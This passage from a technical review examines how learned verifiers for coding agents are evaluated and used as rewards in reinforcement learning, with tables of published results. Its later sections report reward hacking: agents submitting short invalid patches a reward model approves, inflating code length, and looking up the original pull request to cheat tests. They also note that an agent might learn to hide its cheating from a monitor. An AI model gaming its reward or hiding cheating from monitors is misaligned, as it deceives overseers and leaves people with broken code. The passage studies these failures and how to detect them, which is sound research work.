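Researchers should therefore report the average AUC within tasks alongside Best@k, as Gerek and colleagues did for their rubrics. A verifier that only recognises easy tasks gets exactly 0.5 on this measure. Most of the data already exists, since anyone who has computed Best@32 has the scores and test results for all 32 attempts.

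Pooling can also hide calibration errors. If a verifier gives 0.5 to every attempt at two tasks, and the agent always solves one and never the other, the errors cancel and the pooled ECE is zero. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) recommends treating pooled ECE as cautiously as pooled AUC, and notes that pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods.

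Recognising easy tasks is still useful for deciding how much computing time to give each task. Zhou and colleagues used a model's certainty early in its answers to decide how many answers to generate for each maths or science question, and its certainty near the end to weight the votes for the final answer. Their method was 79.5% accurate, compared with 78.7% for a majority vote among 256 answers, and generated 17.6% as many tokens. A coding system could similarly make more attempts at tasks that look difficult, or pass them to a person.

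### Testing for shortcuts

A verifier may rely on shortcuts such as the length of an attempt or the difficulty of the issue. Training a small model on those features alone is a simple way to find out how much they matter. Bulut did this for maths problems, using the stated difficulty, the topic, five simple counts such as the length of the problem text, and the identity of the model making the attempt. This baseline had an AUC of 0.83 without using any part of an answer. Adding 15 measurements from the start of each answer gave 0.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

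For repository tasks, the baseline could use the issue text, the number of steps, the size of the patch and whether the agent submitted anything. If a 30-billion-parameter verifier barely beats this baseline when comparing patches for the same task, the verifier has probably learned little about code.

Another approach is to train separate verifiers on different parts of the input. Jain and colleagues did this with their execution-free verifier in R2E-Gym, and measured how accurately it classified attempts and how well it chose among 26 attempts.

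| Input | Accuracy | Best@26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Patch and trajectory without thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

In the middle row's published label, "Traj. - Thoughts", the dash is a minus sign. This verifier received the agent's actions and their results, but not the agent's comments on them.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies heavily on the agent's thoughts. Their accuracy results support this, since adding the trajectory raises accuracy by 3.8 points, but by only 0.8 when the thoughts are removed. The selection results support it less. Adding the trajectory improves selection by 5.2 points with the thoughts and by 3.8 without them. The difference of 1.4 points is seven tasks, which could be chance.

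The columns may differ because the agent's thoughts mainly reveal how hard a task is. An agent may sound more confident on easy tasks, which would help a verifier classify attempts across tasks but not choose among attempts at the same task. Measuring AUC within tasks for all three verifiers would test this explanation.

This experiment also can't show what the full verifier relies on, because each row comes from a different model. A verifier trained without thoughts may learn to use command outputs that the full verifier doesn't use. To find out what a verifier uses, researchers need to keep it fixed and change its input.

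### Confident remarks and attention weights

The attention analysis of SymPy task 24443, where the verifier approved a wrong patch, also points to the agent's remarks. The agent had found that the code called an `inverse()` method that permutations don't have, and replaced the call with a power of −1. It then wrote that it had reproduced the issue, fixed it, verified the fix, handled edge cases and kept the code backward compatible.

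Jain and colleagues slid a window along the trajectory and averaged the attention on the tokens inside it. The two windows with the most attention contained that closing list and a passage that begins "Great! The fix works." They warn that a verifier may be responding to the tone of such remarks rather than to the patch.

The worry is reasonable, but attention weights are weak evidence for it. They show where the model takes information from at a given layer, but not how much the answer would change if that information were different. The model might also attend to the closing list in any attempt, right or wrong, because the list is a summary and comes near the end of the trajectory. Jain and colleagues don't compare this case with correct attempts, so it isn't clear that the pattern is related to the mistake.

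A more direct test would be to replace the confident closing list with a neutral sentence such as "I have finished editing the file", leave all code and command outputs unchanged, and score the attempt again. A drop from 0.9 to 0.4 would show that the score depends on the remarks. Making the same edit to passing attempts would show whether the remarks help or hurt the ranking. Replacing the text is better than deleting it because attempts that end without a comment are rare in the verifier's training data, and the unfamiliar format could itself lower the score.

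A score that depends on the agent's remarks isn't necessarily biased. An agent is less likely to write that everything works after its script fails, so its remarks can carry information about the patch. In the SymPy case, the agent accurately reported that its script had succeeded but concluded too much from that, and a human reviewer in a hurry might have done the same.

An agent's remarks about whether its patch works are useful evidence if they predict which attempts at the same task succeed. Otherwise, they bias the verifier's scores. Their usefulness can vary between agents, since a claim of success is informative from an agent that admits doubt but not from one that claims success every time. If a system chooses among attempts by both agents, the one that always claims success has an unfair advantage. Reinforcement learning adds a further risk, because an agent could learn to write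 whatever raises its score.

Stronger methods than attention analysis can locate what controls a verdict inside the model, but they don't show whether the verdict is right. Campos and colleagues copied part of a model's internal state from one judgement into another and checked whether the verdict changed to match. In some layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it did so more than 90% of the time. But in a new programming language, the same part of the state predicted whether verdicts were correct no better than parts chosen at random.

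### Other agents, languages and success rates

A verifier's results on one agent don't reliably predict its results on another. Shum and colleagues measured the SWE-Gym verifier on three agents of increasing strength, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.164 to 0.223 and then 0.283. Its AUC was 0.718, 0.776 and 0.752, so checking AUC alone would not have revealed the worsening calibration.

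AUC can also fall when the verifier hasn't changed. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) examines verifier components that each check one requirement, such as the format of an answer. As a policy improves, a larger share of its failures have causes other than breaking that requirement, so the component's AUC on all failures drops towards chance. In one test, a component detected its own kind of failure perfectly, but its overall AUC was between 0.75 and 0.79 because 61% to 67% of the failures were of other kinds.

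Something similar probably happens with coding agents. A verifier that is good at detecting loops and empty patches will have a high AUC on an agent that often produces them, but a much lower AUC once training has removed them. Measurements taken before reinforcement learning can therefore be out of date halfway through training.

A change of programming language can remove nearly all the benefit of training a verifier. Campos and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal state of gpt-oss-20b to predict whether a program was correct. Its AUC was 0.859 in the language it was trained on and 0.693 in others. The model's own probability of answering "Yes" when asked if the program was correct, which needs no extra training, reached 0.691 in the same test. With Qwen3-Coder, the trained classifier stayed slightly ahead, at 0.790 against 0.755. It therefore makes sense to compare a Python-trained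 verifier with a model that hasn't been trained as a verifier before relying on it for Java.

Success rates matter whenever someone interprets a score as a probability or sets a threshold. If passing attempts look the same as in the training data, and failing ones do too, a simple formula corrects for a different success rate:

new odds = old odds × (agent's success odds / training data's success odds)

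Suppose the training data had two successes for every failure, and the new agent solves a fifth of its tasks. The odds of success are then 2 in the training data and 0.25 for the new agent. A score of 0.75 means odds of 3, which the correction changes to 3 × (0.25 / 2) = 0.375, a probability of 0.27. This correction assumes that the new agent's failures resemble those in the training data. If the agent fails in new ways, it is safer to fit the correction on a few hundred of its labelled attempts.

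*Certified by Abstention* (2026) shows how badly an uncorrected threshold can do. The thresholds were set on school maths problems, where a small Qwen model got 64% of its answers wrong, and were meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 64%. On common-sense questions, where the model got 79% wrong, 76% of the answers accepted using one scoring method were wrong. With another method, the figure was 86%, which is worse than accepting every answer.

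A single threshold also affects easy and hard tasks differently. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that 15 verifiers recognised correct answers less often on harder problems, while difficulty had no systematic effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. If this holds for patches, a threshold will discard a larger share of correct patches on hard tasks, where they are rarest.

### Checks in order

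The cheapest checks come first, and a verifier that fails one of them may not be worth testing further.

1. **Collect the right attempts.** Run the agent that the verifier will judge, at least eight times per task, on repositories that contributed nothing to the verifier's training data.
2. **Count the attempts without a score.** If more than a few percent exceed the context window, fix that before interpreting any other result.
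3. **Compute Best@k and the share of the possible gain.** Compare the verifier with a random pick and with simple rules, such as choosing the shortest attempt that ends in a patch.
4. **Compute AUC within tasks.** For the margin of error, resample whole tasks, as Campos and colleagues do, because 32 attempts at one task are not 32 independent pieces of evidence.
5. **Compare it with a baseline that can't see the code.** Use the issue text, the number of steps and the size of the patch.
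6. **Compute ECE, if the size of the scores matters.** Do it for all attempts, for the selected ones, and for easy and hard tasks separately. Correct the scores on one set of tasks and test the correction on another.
7. **Edit the agent's remarks and score the attempts again.** Keep the code and command outputs the same, and check both the change in scores and the change in selected patches.
8. **Repeat steps 2 to 7 under new conditions.** Use at least one agent from a different developer, one other programming language if the system will need it, and an agent with a much higher or lower success rate.
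9. **Read the worst disagreements.** Look at failing attempts with the highest scores and passing attempts with the lowest. Some will be mistakes by the verifier, and others will be correct patches that an overly strict test rejected.
10. **Keep checking during reinforcement learning.** Every so often, run the hidden tests on a sample of new attempts and recompute AUC within tasks. Stop if the verifier's average score rises while the success rate doesn't.

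## Using a verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning

Most projects that train coding agents by reinforcement learning use GRPO or a close relative of it. The policy makes a group of attempts at one task, and each attempt's reward determines its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose an attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes the hidden tests and 0 if it fails. If two of four attempts pass, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the passing attempts get an advantage of +1 and the failing ones −1. If all four pass or all four fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task.

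This wastes a lot of compute. With eight attempts per task, a policy with a 10% chance of solving a task fails all eight 43% of the time, and one with a 2% chance fails all eight 85% of the time. The usual remedy is to pick tasks of medium difficulty. *SWE-Universe* (2026), which describes a large collection of repository tasks used to train Alibaba's Qwen models, first runs the starting model on the tasks and drops those that are too easy or too hard. But the policy has the most to learn from some of the hard tasks.

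Using a verifier's score as the reward offers a way to keep tasks in training when every attempt fails. Four failing attempts will rarely get exactly the same score, so their advantages differ. Training can then favor an attempt that edited the right function over one that submitted nothing.

### Four failing attempts

Suppose all four attempts at the `kernS` task fail, and two verifiers of similar quality score them.

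| Failing attempt | Score, verifier 1 | Advantage | Score, verifier 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | −1.41 | 0.13 | +1.41 |
| B | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| C | 0.12 | 0 | 0.11 | −1.41 |
| D | 0.14 | +1.41 | 0.12 | 0 |

With verifier 1, attempt D scores only 0.02 above the average, but the standard deviation is 0.014, so D's advantage is +1.41, more than a passing attempt gets when half the group passes. Scores of 0.10, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90 would produce the same advantages, so the size of the gap between good and bad attempts has no effect here.

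The two verifiers' scores never differ by more than 0.03 for any attempt, but training with verifier 1 makes the policy less likely to produce attempt A, while training with verifier 2 makes it more likely. If such small differences in score reflect the length of the attempt or the tone of the agent's comments, this noise changes the policy as much as a real difference in quality would.

One way to limit this is to leave out the division. The leave-one-out method only subtracts the average reward of the other attempts in the group, so small differences in reward produce small advantages. With verifier 1, attempt D would get an advantage of 0.14 − 0.113 = 0.027, while the only passing attempt among four would get 1 under a pass-or-fail reward.

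Another option is to score each attempt several times and average the results. This works if the verifier's output varies from run to run, as it does when the verifier searches the repository or writes an analysis. A verifier that reads the trajectory once and outputs YES or NO gives nearly the same score every time, so averaging doesn't remove its errors.

### Whether ranking the failures helps

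*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a policy can learn from comparisons between failed attempts. The policy itself makes the comparisons, without a separately trained verifier. Given the reference patch, it compares pairs of its own failed attempts at a task and picks the one that made more progress. The method combines these choices into a ranking and converts it into a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15, so a failing attempt always gets a lower reward than a passing one. Attempts near the middle of the ranking get neither a bonus nor a penalty.

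Qwen3-14B was trained on R2E-Gym tasks for 270 steps and evaluated three times on SWE-bench Verified. As a control, the model was also trained with random bonuses of the same size.

| Reward | Average resolve rate | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Tests and random bonuses | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| Tests and ranked failures | 33.2% | 46.6% |

The random bonuses left the average resolve rate unchanged and lowered Pass@3 by 2.2 points, or 11 tasks. This suggests that breaking ties between equal rewards doesn't improve the policy unless the ranking contains some information. When Wu and colleagues gave every attempt a bonus based on its rank, including attempts near the middle, the resolve rate was 32.0%, 1.2 points lower than with their full method. This fits the idea that small differences in rank are mostly noise.

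Ranking the passing attempts added little. With bonuses for passing attempts only, the resolve rate was 32.0% and Pass@3 fell to 44.0%. With bonuses for both passing and failing attempts, the resolve rate was 33.1%, about the same as with failures alone.

The gains are small, and repeated evaluations of one trained model don't show how much the result would vary between training runs. With 400 training steps, the gain was 2.6 points. For Qwen3-32B it was 1.1 points, which is within the variation between evaluations. But the ranking did better in all three comparisons, and in the same three on SWE-bench-Live Lite, a benchmark built from more recent issues.

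The limit of 0.15 offers only partial protection. When every attempt at a task fails, the rewards consist entirely of these bonuses and penalties, so if the trainer divides by the standard deviation, limits of 0.15 and 0.015 produce the same advantages. The limit only matters when a group contains both passes and failures, or when the trainer uses leave-one-out.

### The reward in SWE-RM

Shum and colleagues combine test results with the score s from their verifier, which lies between 0 and 1:

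reward = 1 + s, if the attempt passes the tests

reward = −0.5 + s, if the agent didn't finish

reward = s, otherwise

A passing attempt earns a reward between 1 and 2, and a finished failure earns between 0 and 1. A passing attempt therefore never earns less than one that doesn't pass, however badly the verifier misjudges them. Unfinished attempts earn between −0.5 and 0.5, so they can earn more than finished failures. For example, an unfinished attempt with a verifier score of 0.8 earns 0.3, while a finished failure with a verifier score of 0.2 earns 0.2. This could be sensible, since an agent that ran out of steps near the right fix may have done better work than one that quickly submitted a nonsensical patch.

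The next table is a worked example with a group of four attempts. For simplicity, the tests-only reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else.

| Attempt | Verifier score | Combined reward | Advantage, tests only | Advantage, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 0.3 | 1.3 | +1.73 | +1.39 |
| Finished, fails | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.58 | +0.50 |
| Finished, fails | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.58 | −1.06 |
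| Unfinished | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.58 | −0.83 |

The passing attempt still has the highest advantage, but the failed attempt that the verifier scored 0.9 now has a positive advantage too, so training makes it more likely. This can happen even when every pass gets a higher reward than every failure, because an attempt only has to beat the group average to have a positive advantage. If the patch is correct and the test is too strict, the verifier's score corrects a bad label. If the patch is wrong, the policy learns to produce more patches of the kind that the verifier scores too highly.

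### What the score added in training

Shum and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on coding-agent trajectories, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, with 16 attempts per task and up to 100 steps per attempt. They used GSPO, which limits each update differently from GRPO but calculates advantages in the same way.

On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained with a reward combining tests and the verifier's score resolved 54.8% of the tasks in one attempt, 15 tasks more than the policy trained with tests alone, which resolved 51.8%. The policy trained with the verifier's score alone improved faster at first but did less well later in training. Shum and colleagues attribute the weaker later results to errors in the scores.

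They also tested the trained policies on four other benchmarks, including a policy trained with the scores of a verifier they call poorly calibrated.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and score | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Score only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
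| Poorly calibrated score only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The combined reward scores highest on every benchmark, 1.5 to 2.5 points above tests alone. Each lead could be due to chance. The Terminal Bench percentages, for instance, are consistent with a set of 80 tasks, so the lead there would be only two tasks. Five small leads in the same direction are stronger evidence than any one of them, but all five come from the same trained models, so a lucky training run could have produced them all.

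The source of the improvement is less certain. The combined reward also penalizes unfinished attempts, which a purely test-based reward wouldn't do, so some of the gain may come from teaching the policy to finish. The test part of the reward uses only fail-to-pass tests, so the verifier may also have helped by giving lower scores to patches that break other features. Running the regression tests would catch these patches more directly, and a reward that included them would be a stronger baseline.

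On all four of these benchmarks, the policy rewarded only with the verifier's score did as well as the one rewarded with test results. But the verifier was itself trained on test results, from tasks in the same two collections and others. If its training tasks overlap with the policy's, it had already seen labelled attempts at some of the tasks it was scoring. It would probably be less accurate on tasks from repositories where nobody can run tests, which is where a score-only reward would be most useful.

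The policy trained with the poorly calibrated verifier solved 37% to 50% fewer tasks than the one trained on tests. This shows that a bad verifier can be worse than no verifier, but calibration may not be the reason. The verifier learned from 5,000 trajectories instead of about 100,000, and its trajectories all came from another model and a single source of tasks, with two failures for every success. Shum and colleagues describe it as having a lower AUC as well as worse calibration. Calibration may also not explain the experiment in which two verifiers were equally good at selection but one made training collapse.

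### Whether calibration makes updates unbiased

The mathematical argument that Shum and colleagues make for calibration concerns plain policy gradient, a simpler method than GRPO, in which the average update to the model is

E[ r(τ) × ∇ log π(τ) ]

Here τ is an attempt, r(τ) is the verifier's score, and ∇ log π(τ) is the change to the model's weights that makes the attempt more likely. E is the average over all the attempts the policy might make. The ideal update replaces r(τ) with c(τ), which is 1 if the attempt is truly correct and 0 otherwise.

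If a verifier is calibrated, the average correctness c of attempts with the same score r equals r. Shum and colleagues conclude that replacing c with r as the reward leaves the average update unchanged, so a calibrated verifier adds no bias.

That step needs another condition, because attempts with the same score can involve very different actions. For this reason, the policy learns nothing from a verifier that gives every attempt the average success rate, even though that verifier is calibrated. Suppose half of the policy's attempts at a task run a reproduction script before submitting and are all correct, while the other half skip the script and are all wrong. Training on the true labels would make the policy run the script more often, but if every attempt scores 0.5, training favours neither running it nor skipping it.

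The argument does hold for plain policy gradient if, among attempts with the same score, correctness is unrelated to what the agent did. A verifier whose score was each attempt's exact chance of success would meet this condition. But that requires much more than calibration, because the verifier would also have to separate good attempts from bad ones as well as the available information allows.

Shum and colleagues also state that poor calibration always makes updates more variable. Halving all of a calibrated verifier's scores is a counterexample, because it ruins the calibration but halves every update, which reduces the variance of the updates to a quarter.

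GRPO makes calibration matter even less for training. It subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, so adding the same amount to every score in the group, or scaling them all, has no effect. The amount added can differ from task to task. If the score is the whole reward, a verifier could score every attempt at one task 0.3 too high and every attempt at another 0.2 too low without changing training, though these errors would worsen both its ECE and its pooled AUC.

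This kind of training depends on how the verifier ranks the attempts within each task and how far apart it scores them. Shum and colleagues' argument about AUC therefore applies better here, as long as researchers measure AUC within tasks.

The scale of the scores does matter in the combined reward, because a pass always adds exactly 1. If all the scores lie between 0.45 and 0.55, test results account for nearly all of the reward differences in a group with both passes and failures. If the scores range from 0 to 1, a failing patch scored near 1 can earn almost the same reward as a passing patch scored near 0. Adding the same amount to every score still has no effect, because it cancels out within the group.

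### A fixed gap between passes and failures

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, use a reward that keeps this gap open:

reward = γ + (1 − γ)s, if the attempt passes the tests

reward = (1 − γ)s, otherwise

γ lies between 0.5 and 1, so every pass earns at least 2γ − 1 more than every failure. With γ = 0.75, failures earn at most 0.25 and passes at least 0.75. For finished attempts, SWE-RM's reward is twice the reward in the borderline case of γ = 0.5, and the doubling makes no difference in GRPO. In the group of four above, the failure with a verifier score of 0.9 would get an advantage of −0.34 with γ = 0.75, instead of +0.50. But when every attempt fails, γ cancels out, so the verifier's scores alone determine the advantages, and γ does not make them any smaller.

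The score comes from a trained model that judges an attempt against a rubric for the issue. The rubric can list the files and functions the agent should change, the kind of edit it should make, and a reasonable number of steps. It can also require the agent not to repeat useless checks. Han and colleagues trained the model on pairs of attempts to score a passing attempt above a failing one. When the test results didn't decide between the two, they trained it to favor the attempt that a general model rated higher under the rubric.

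During reinforcement learning, the verifier in *SWE-TRACE* scores only the finished trajectory, although the paper's abstract mentions feedback on intermediate steps. Every action in an attempt therefore receives the same advantage, even a bad edit that the agent later corrected. Scoring each step could avoid this, but *SWE-TRACE* doesn't test step scores as a training reward.

The rubric can still change how an agent works, because the score covers the whole process, not just the patch. Han and colleagues compared this reward with one based on tests alone, starting from the same fine-tuned models.

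| Model | Reward | Resolve rate | Tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Tests only | 36.2% | 29,800 |
| Qwen3-4B | Tests and rubric score | 38.9% | 26,800 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tests only | 61.1% | 30,600 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tests and rubric score | 63.5% | 27,600 |

The gains of 2.7 and 2.4 points are close to the 3 points that Shum and colleagues report, and token use fell by about 10%. A pass-or-fail reward scores short and long successful attempts the same, whereas a rubric with a step budget favors short ones. A simple length penalty, which needs no learned model, could achieve some of the same reduction in token use.

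Han and colleagues score individual steps when they run the trained agent. The policy proposes several actions, and the rubric model picks which one the agent carries out. This raised the larger model's resolve rate from 63.5% to 71.2%, while choosing among complete attempts reached 69.9% and took nearly twice as long. The step scores help the agent choose its next action, but this result doesn't show that they would remain reliable after many rounds of training against them.

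### Rewarding an agent without running tests

*Dockerless* entirely replaces tests in the reward with a verifier that compares a patch with the reference patch and searches the repository for evidence. The same verifier filters the data for fine-tuning. In both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the training attempts come from a plain Linux system without the packages that each repository needs.

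The developers collected 16,000 attempts by an agent, had the verifier score each final patch twice, and kept the 4,000 attempts with the highest average scores. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on these attempts, then trained it with GRPO for 50 steps, using eight attempts per task. The table shows resolve rates on three benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
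|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| Fine-tuning on all 16,000 attempts | 58.8% | 41.3% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 4,000 random attempts | 58.2% | 44.3% | 32.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 4,000 attempts from working environments | 60.0% | 48.3% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the top 4,000 attempts | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| Top 4,000, then DeepSWE verifier as reward | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
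| Top 4,000, then Dockerless as reward | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Top 4,000, then tests as reward | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

The verifier works well as a filter for training data. Training on all the attempts, or on a random quarter of them, did not improve the model on SWE-bench Verified or Pro. Training on the quarter the verifier scored highest beat training on the random quarter by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all three benchmarks, and did about as well as training on attempts made with each repository's packages installed. Verifier errors also do less harm in filtering than in reinforcement learning, because filtering happens once, before training, and the policy cannot adapt to them.

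The ranking covers attempts at all tasks together, so it probably selects many attempts at easy tasks. Choosing the best attempts at each task might give the agent more varied examples.

In *Dockerless*, reinforcement learning with the verifier as the reward improved the fine-tuned model by 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 1.8 points when tests were the reward, a difference of two tasks. On Multilingual, the verifier added 2.3 points and tests added 3.6. On Pro, the verifier added nothing. The small gap on Verified is weak evidence that the verifier is a good reward, because tests, the best available reward, added so little there that even a mediocre reward would come close.

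The complete procedure improved on the original model by 2.4 points on Verified, 8.7 on Multilingual and 2.9 on Pro. Fine-tuning produced most of the gain on Multilingual and all of the gain on Pro. The gain on Verified was 12 tasks, over half of which came from reinforcement learning.

The two agents in the comparison with tests also differed in more than their reward. The agent rewarded by tests trained in environments where it could run the project's code, while the agent rewarded by the verifier often could not run it. The verifier may therefore be a slightly better substitute for tests than the table suggests. Working environments seem to help most with compiled languages. After fine-tuning, the model trained on attempts from working environments scored 7.0 points higher on Rust tasks and 13.3 points higher on C tasks, perhaps because those attempts included the compiler's error messages.

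Using the DeepSWE verifier as the reward did not improve the result on SWE-bench Verified and slightly lowered the other two results, though the verifier's task was harder if it was not given a reference patch.

Xu and colleagues showed that a verifier that doesn't see a reference patch can also train an agent. Their R4P verifier, which reads four patches together, provided the only reward for an agent built on Qwen3-32B that can search and edit code but can't run it. In 300 training steps, the agent's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose by 10.0 points to 26.2%, and it kept rising as the reward rose. R4P classifies only about 72% of patches correctly, so a reward with many errors can still improve an agent. However, the agent's initial resolve rate was very low, and Xu and colleagues didn't train the same agent with tests for comparison.

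### When agents exploit a learned reward

If a verifier gives undeserved high scores to a few unusual attempts, training makes such attempts more common. The average reward then rises while the agent gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

*SWE-World* (2026) uses a learned verifier as the reward for training a coding agent on repository tasks. The agent works in a sandbox, but language models simulate running the repository's code. One model predicts what the code would print, and another predicts the result of the hidden tests and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The reward model receives the agent's patch, the reference patch and the text of the tests. An agent that never submits its work gets only half of the predicted reward.

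The developers trained a policy with each of two 32-billion-parameter versions of the reward model. One writes out its reasoning before it predicts the test report, and the other predicts the report directly. With the direct version, the agent's attempts became far shorter after about step 20, because the policy had learned to submit short, invalid solutions that the reward model marked as correct. With the version that reasons first, the reward rose steadily and the attempts became only a little shorter.

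In a smaller experiment with 4,000 training examples for each version, the direct version predicted the test result correctly 57.8% of the time and the reasoning version 71.2%. The final reasoning model reached 75.4%. About 22% of the attempts it approved were failures, but the policy didn't find an easy way to produce such failures during this run. The policy's resolve rate rose from 52.0% after fine-tuning to 55.0%.

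A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of attempts can't guarantee stable training when the verifier is used as the reward. A verifier that is wrong 25% of the time on scattered, subtle cases may be safer than one that is wrong 5% of the time but always approves a short patch with a confident comment. Tracking the length of attempts can reveal this second kind of error, as it did in *SWE-World*.

Most of the successful training runs were short. *Dockerless* trained for 50 steps and R4P for 300, so neither result shows what happens when a policy trains against the same verifier for much longer.

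*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes similar exploitation in web page design. When a model judged pages from their code and screenshots, the policy learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that clicks, scrolls and types in the page and scores recordings of what happens. This judge was harder to exploit, and training with it led to higher scores on held-out tasks while code length stayed stable.

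### What recent laboratory reports use

For repository tasks, the same report uses tests rather than a learned score as the reward. *SWE-Universe* also describes a pass-or-fail reward, and reports that Qwen3-Max-Thinking reached 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified after this training. *CodeMidas* (2026) uses GRPO with automatically written tests and no learned verifier. Several Qwen Team members co-wrote *SWE-RM*, so the team knew about learned rewards when it chose tests. The team doesn't report whether it tried learned rewards at full scale.

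*The Verification Horizon* gives a general reason to be wary of learned rewards. The paper considered training a reward model on developers' reactions to a coding assistant, but expected a stronger policy to exploit the gap between the model's scores and what users want, so it trained the assistant directly on the feedback instead.

Agents can also exploit rewards based on tests. During training, the Qwen Team's agents learned to look up the original pull request or find other copies of the solution. The team added a monitor that checks each attempt's commands, network access and file changes against a list of suspicious patterns, and penalises attempts that match. A reviewing agent regularly reads new attempts and adds patterns to the list.

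The next table gives the results on SWE-bench Verified. The last column adds the two before it.

| Training | Passed without a suspicious pattern | Passed with one | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 36.5% | 41.4% | 77.8% |
| Tests and monitor | 65.0% | 0.7% | 65.7% |

The agent trained without the monitor scores 12 points higher on test results alone, but the monitor flagged more than half of its passing attempts.

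The team used the same monitor to train the agent and to count the remaining suspicious attempts, so the count would also fall if the agent learned to hide its cheating. The regular reviews make this less likely, but a separate check by people or by a different monitor would be better evidence that the agent had stopped cheating.

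## What verifiers show beyond the passing of tests

Researchers use hidden tests to label a verifier's training attempts as successes or failures. They then grade the verifier with Best@k, which counts how many of its chosen patches pass a benchmark's hidden tests. A high Best@k therefore shows that the verifier predicts test results well, but not whether it can spot an incorrect patch that passes the tests.

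A verifier that could recognize wrong patches that pass the tests would get no credit for it. Suppose one attempt at the `kernS` task returns the expected answer only for the exact text in the issue, and another fixes the bug properly. Both pass, so selecting either one gets the same score. But if the second attempt fixes the bug and breaks one regression test, a verifier that rejects the first patch as a cheat selects the second and fails the task. Rejecting a wrong patch that passes can therefore lower Best@k but never raise it, and it also tends to lower AUC.

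Training also teaches verifiers to agree with the tests. *Dockerless* kept only the runs in which the teacher model's verdict matched the test results. The training data therefore contain no example of a judge rejecting a passing patch, even when the teacher had searched the repository and found a real defect that the tests don't cover. SWE-CRITIX's reinforcement learning penalizes such a rejection with a reward of −1.

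### Whether more data fixes bad labels

Some labels are always wrong, and whether a large training set averages out the errors depends on the kind of error. Shum and colleagues rely on this averaging for SWE-RM.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python plotting library. The task is to make `PolyFit`, a curve-fitting function, handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The hidden test covers only the case where both have missing values. One agent's patch removes the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two end up with different lengths. It passes the test but fails when only x has missing values.

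Suppose 100 patches pass and 10 of them are wrong in this way. If the errors are random, the tests do check for the mistake, but an unreliable test passes one in ten of the patches that make it. Another 90 patches with the same mistake therefore failed. A verifier trained on all 100 patches with the mistake learns to score such patches at about 0.10, because only 10 are labelled as successes. That score correctly marks them as likely to be wrong, despite the 10 bad labels.

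If the tests never check a particular case, patches that mishandle only that case all pass. A verifier trained on 10 such patches, all labelled as successes, learns to score them as highly as correct ones. Ten times as much data contains 100 of them with the same label, so the extra data only makes the verifier more confident in the error.

The benchmark can't reveal this problem if its tests have the same gap. Here is how three verifiers would do on the 100 passing patches.

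| Verifier | Agrees with the tests | Agrees with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Approves all 100 | 100% | 90% |
| Rejects the 10 wrong patches | 90% | 100% |
| Rejects 10 correct patches | 90% | 80% |

By the tests, the first verifier is the best, and the other two are equally good.

Real training sets fall between these cases. Other projects may well test what happens when only one input has missing values, and a verifier trained on those tasks could recognise the mistake in seaborn too. Variety can therefore correct a gap peculiar to one task, but not one that all the tasks share. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) identifies a shared gap, which is that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. A patch still passes if it breaks something that only other test files cover, so the resulting labels don't train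 a verifier to treat such damage as a fault. Code quality is another shared gap, because functional tests don't fail when code is duplicated or hard to read.

### How often passing patches are wrong

Estimates depend heavily on what counts as a problem. All four in this table use passing patches from SWE-bench Verified.

| Check | Passing patches | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Run all of the project's own tests | 877 | 7.8% |
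| Find patches that behave differently, then inspect a sample | 877 | About 11% |
| Write extra tests, counting only 26 weakly tested tasks | 584 | 15.7% |
| Ask maintainers whether they would merge the patch | 265 | About half |

The first two rows come from Wang, Pradel and Liu, who studied three coding agents. They ran every test file instead of only the changed ones and found 68 patches that break something. In a Django task about decoding session data, for example, one agent's patch passed the official tests but failed an existing test of the older decoding function.

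They then built a tool, PatchDiff, to look for errors that no existing test catches. It prompts GPT-4o-mini with the agent's patch and the reference patch to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. A patch can behave differently from the developers' fix without being wrong, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

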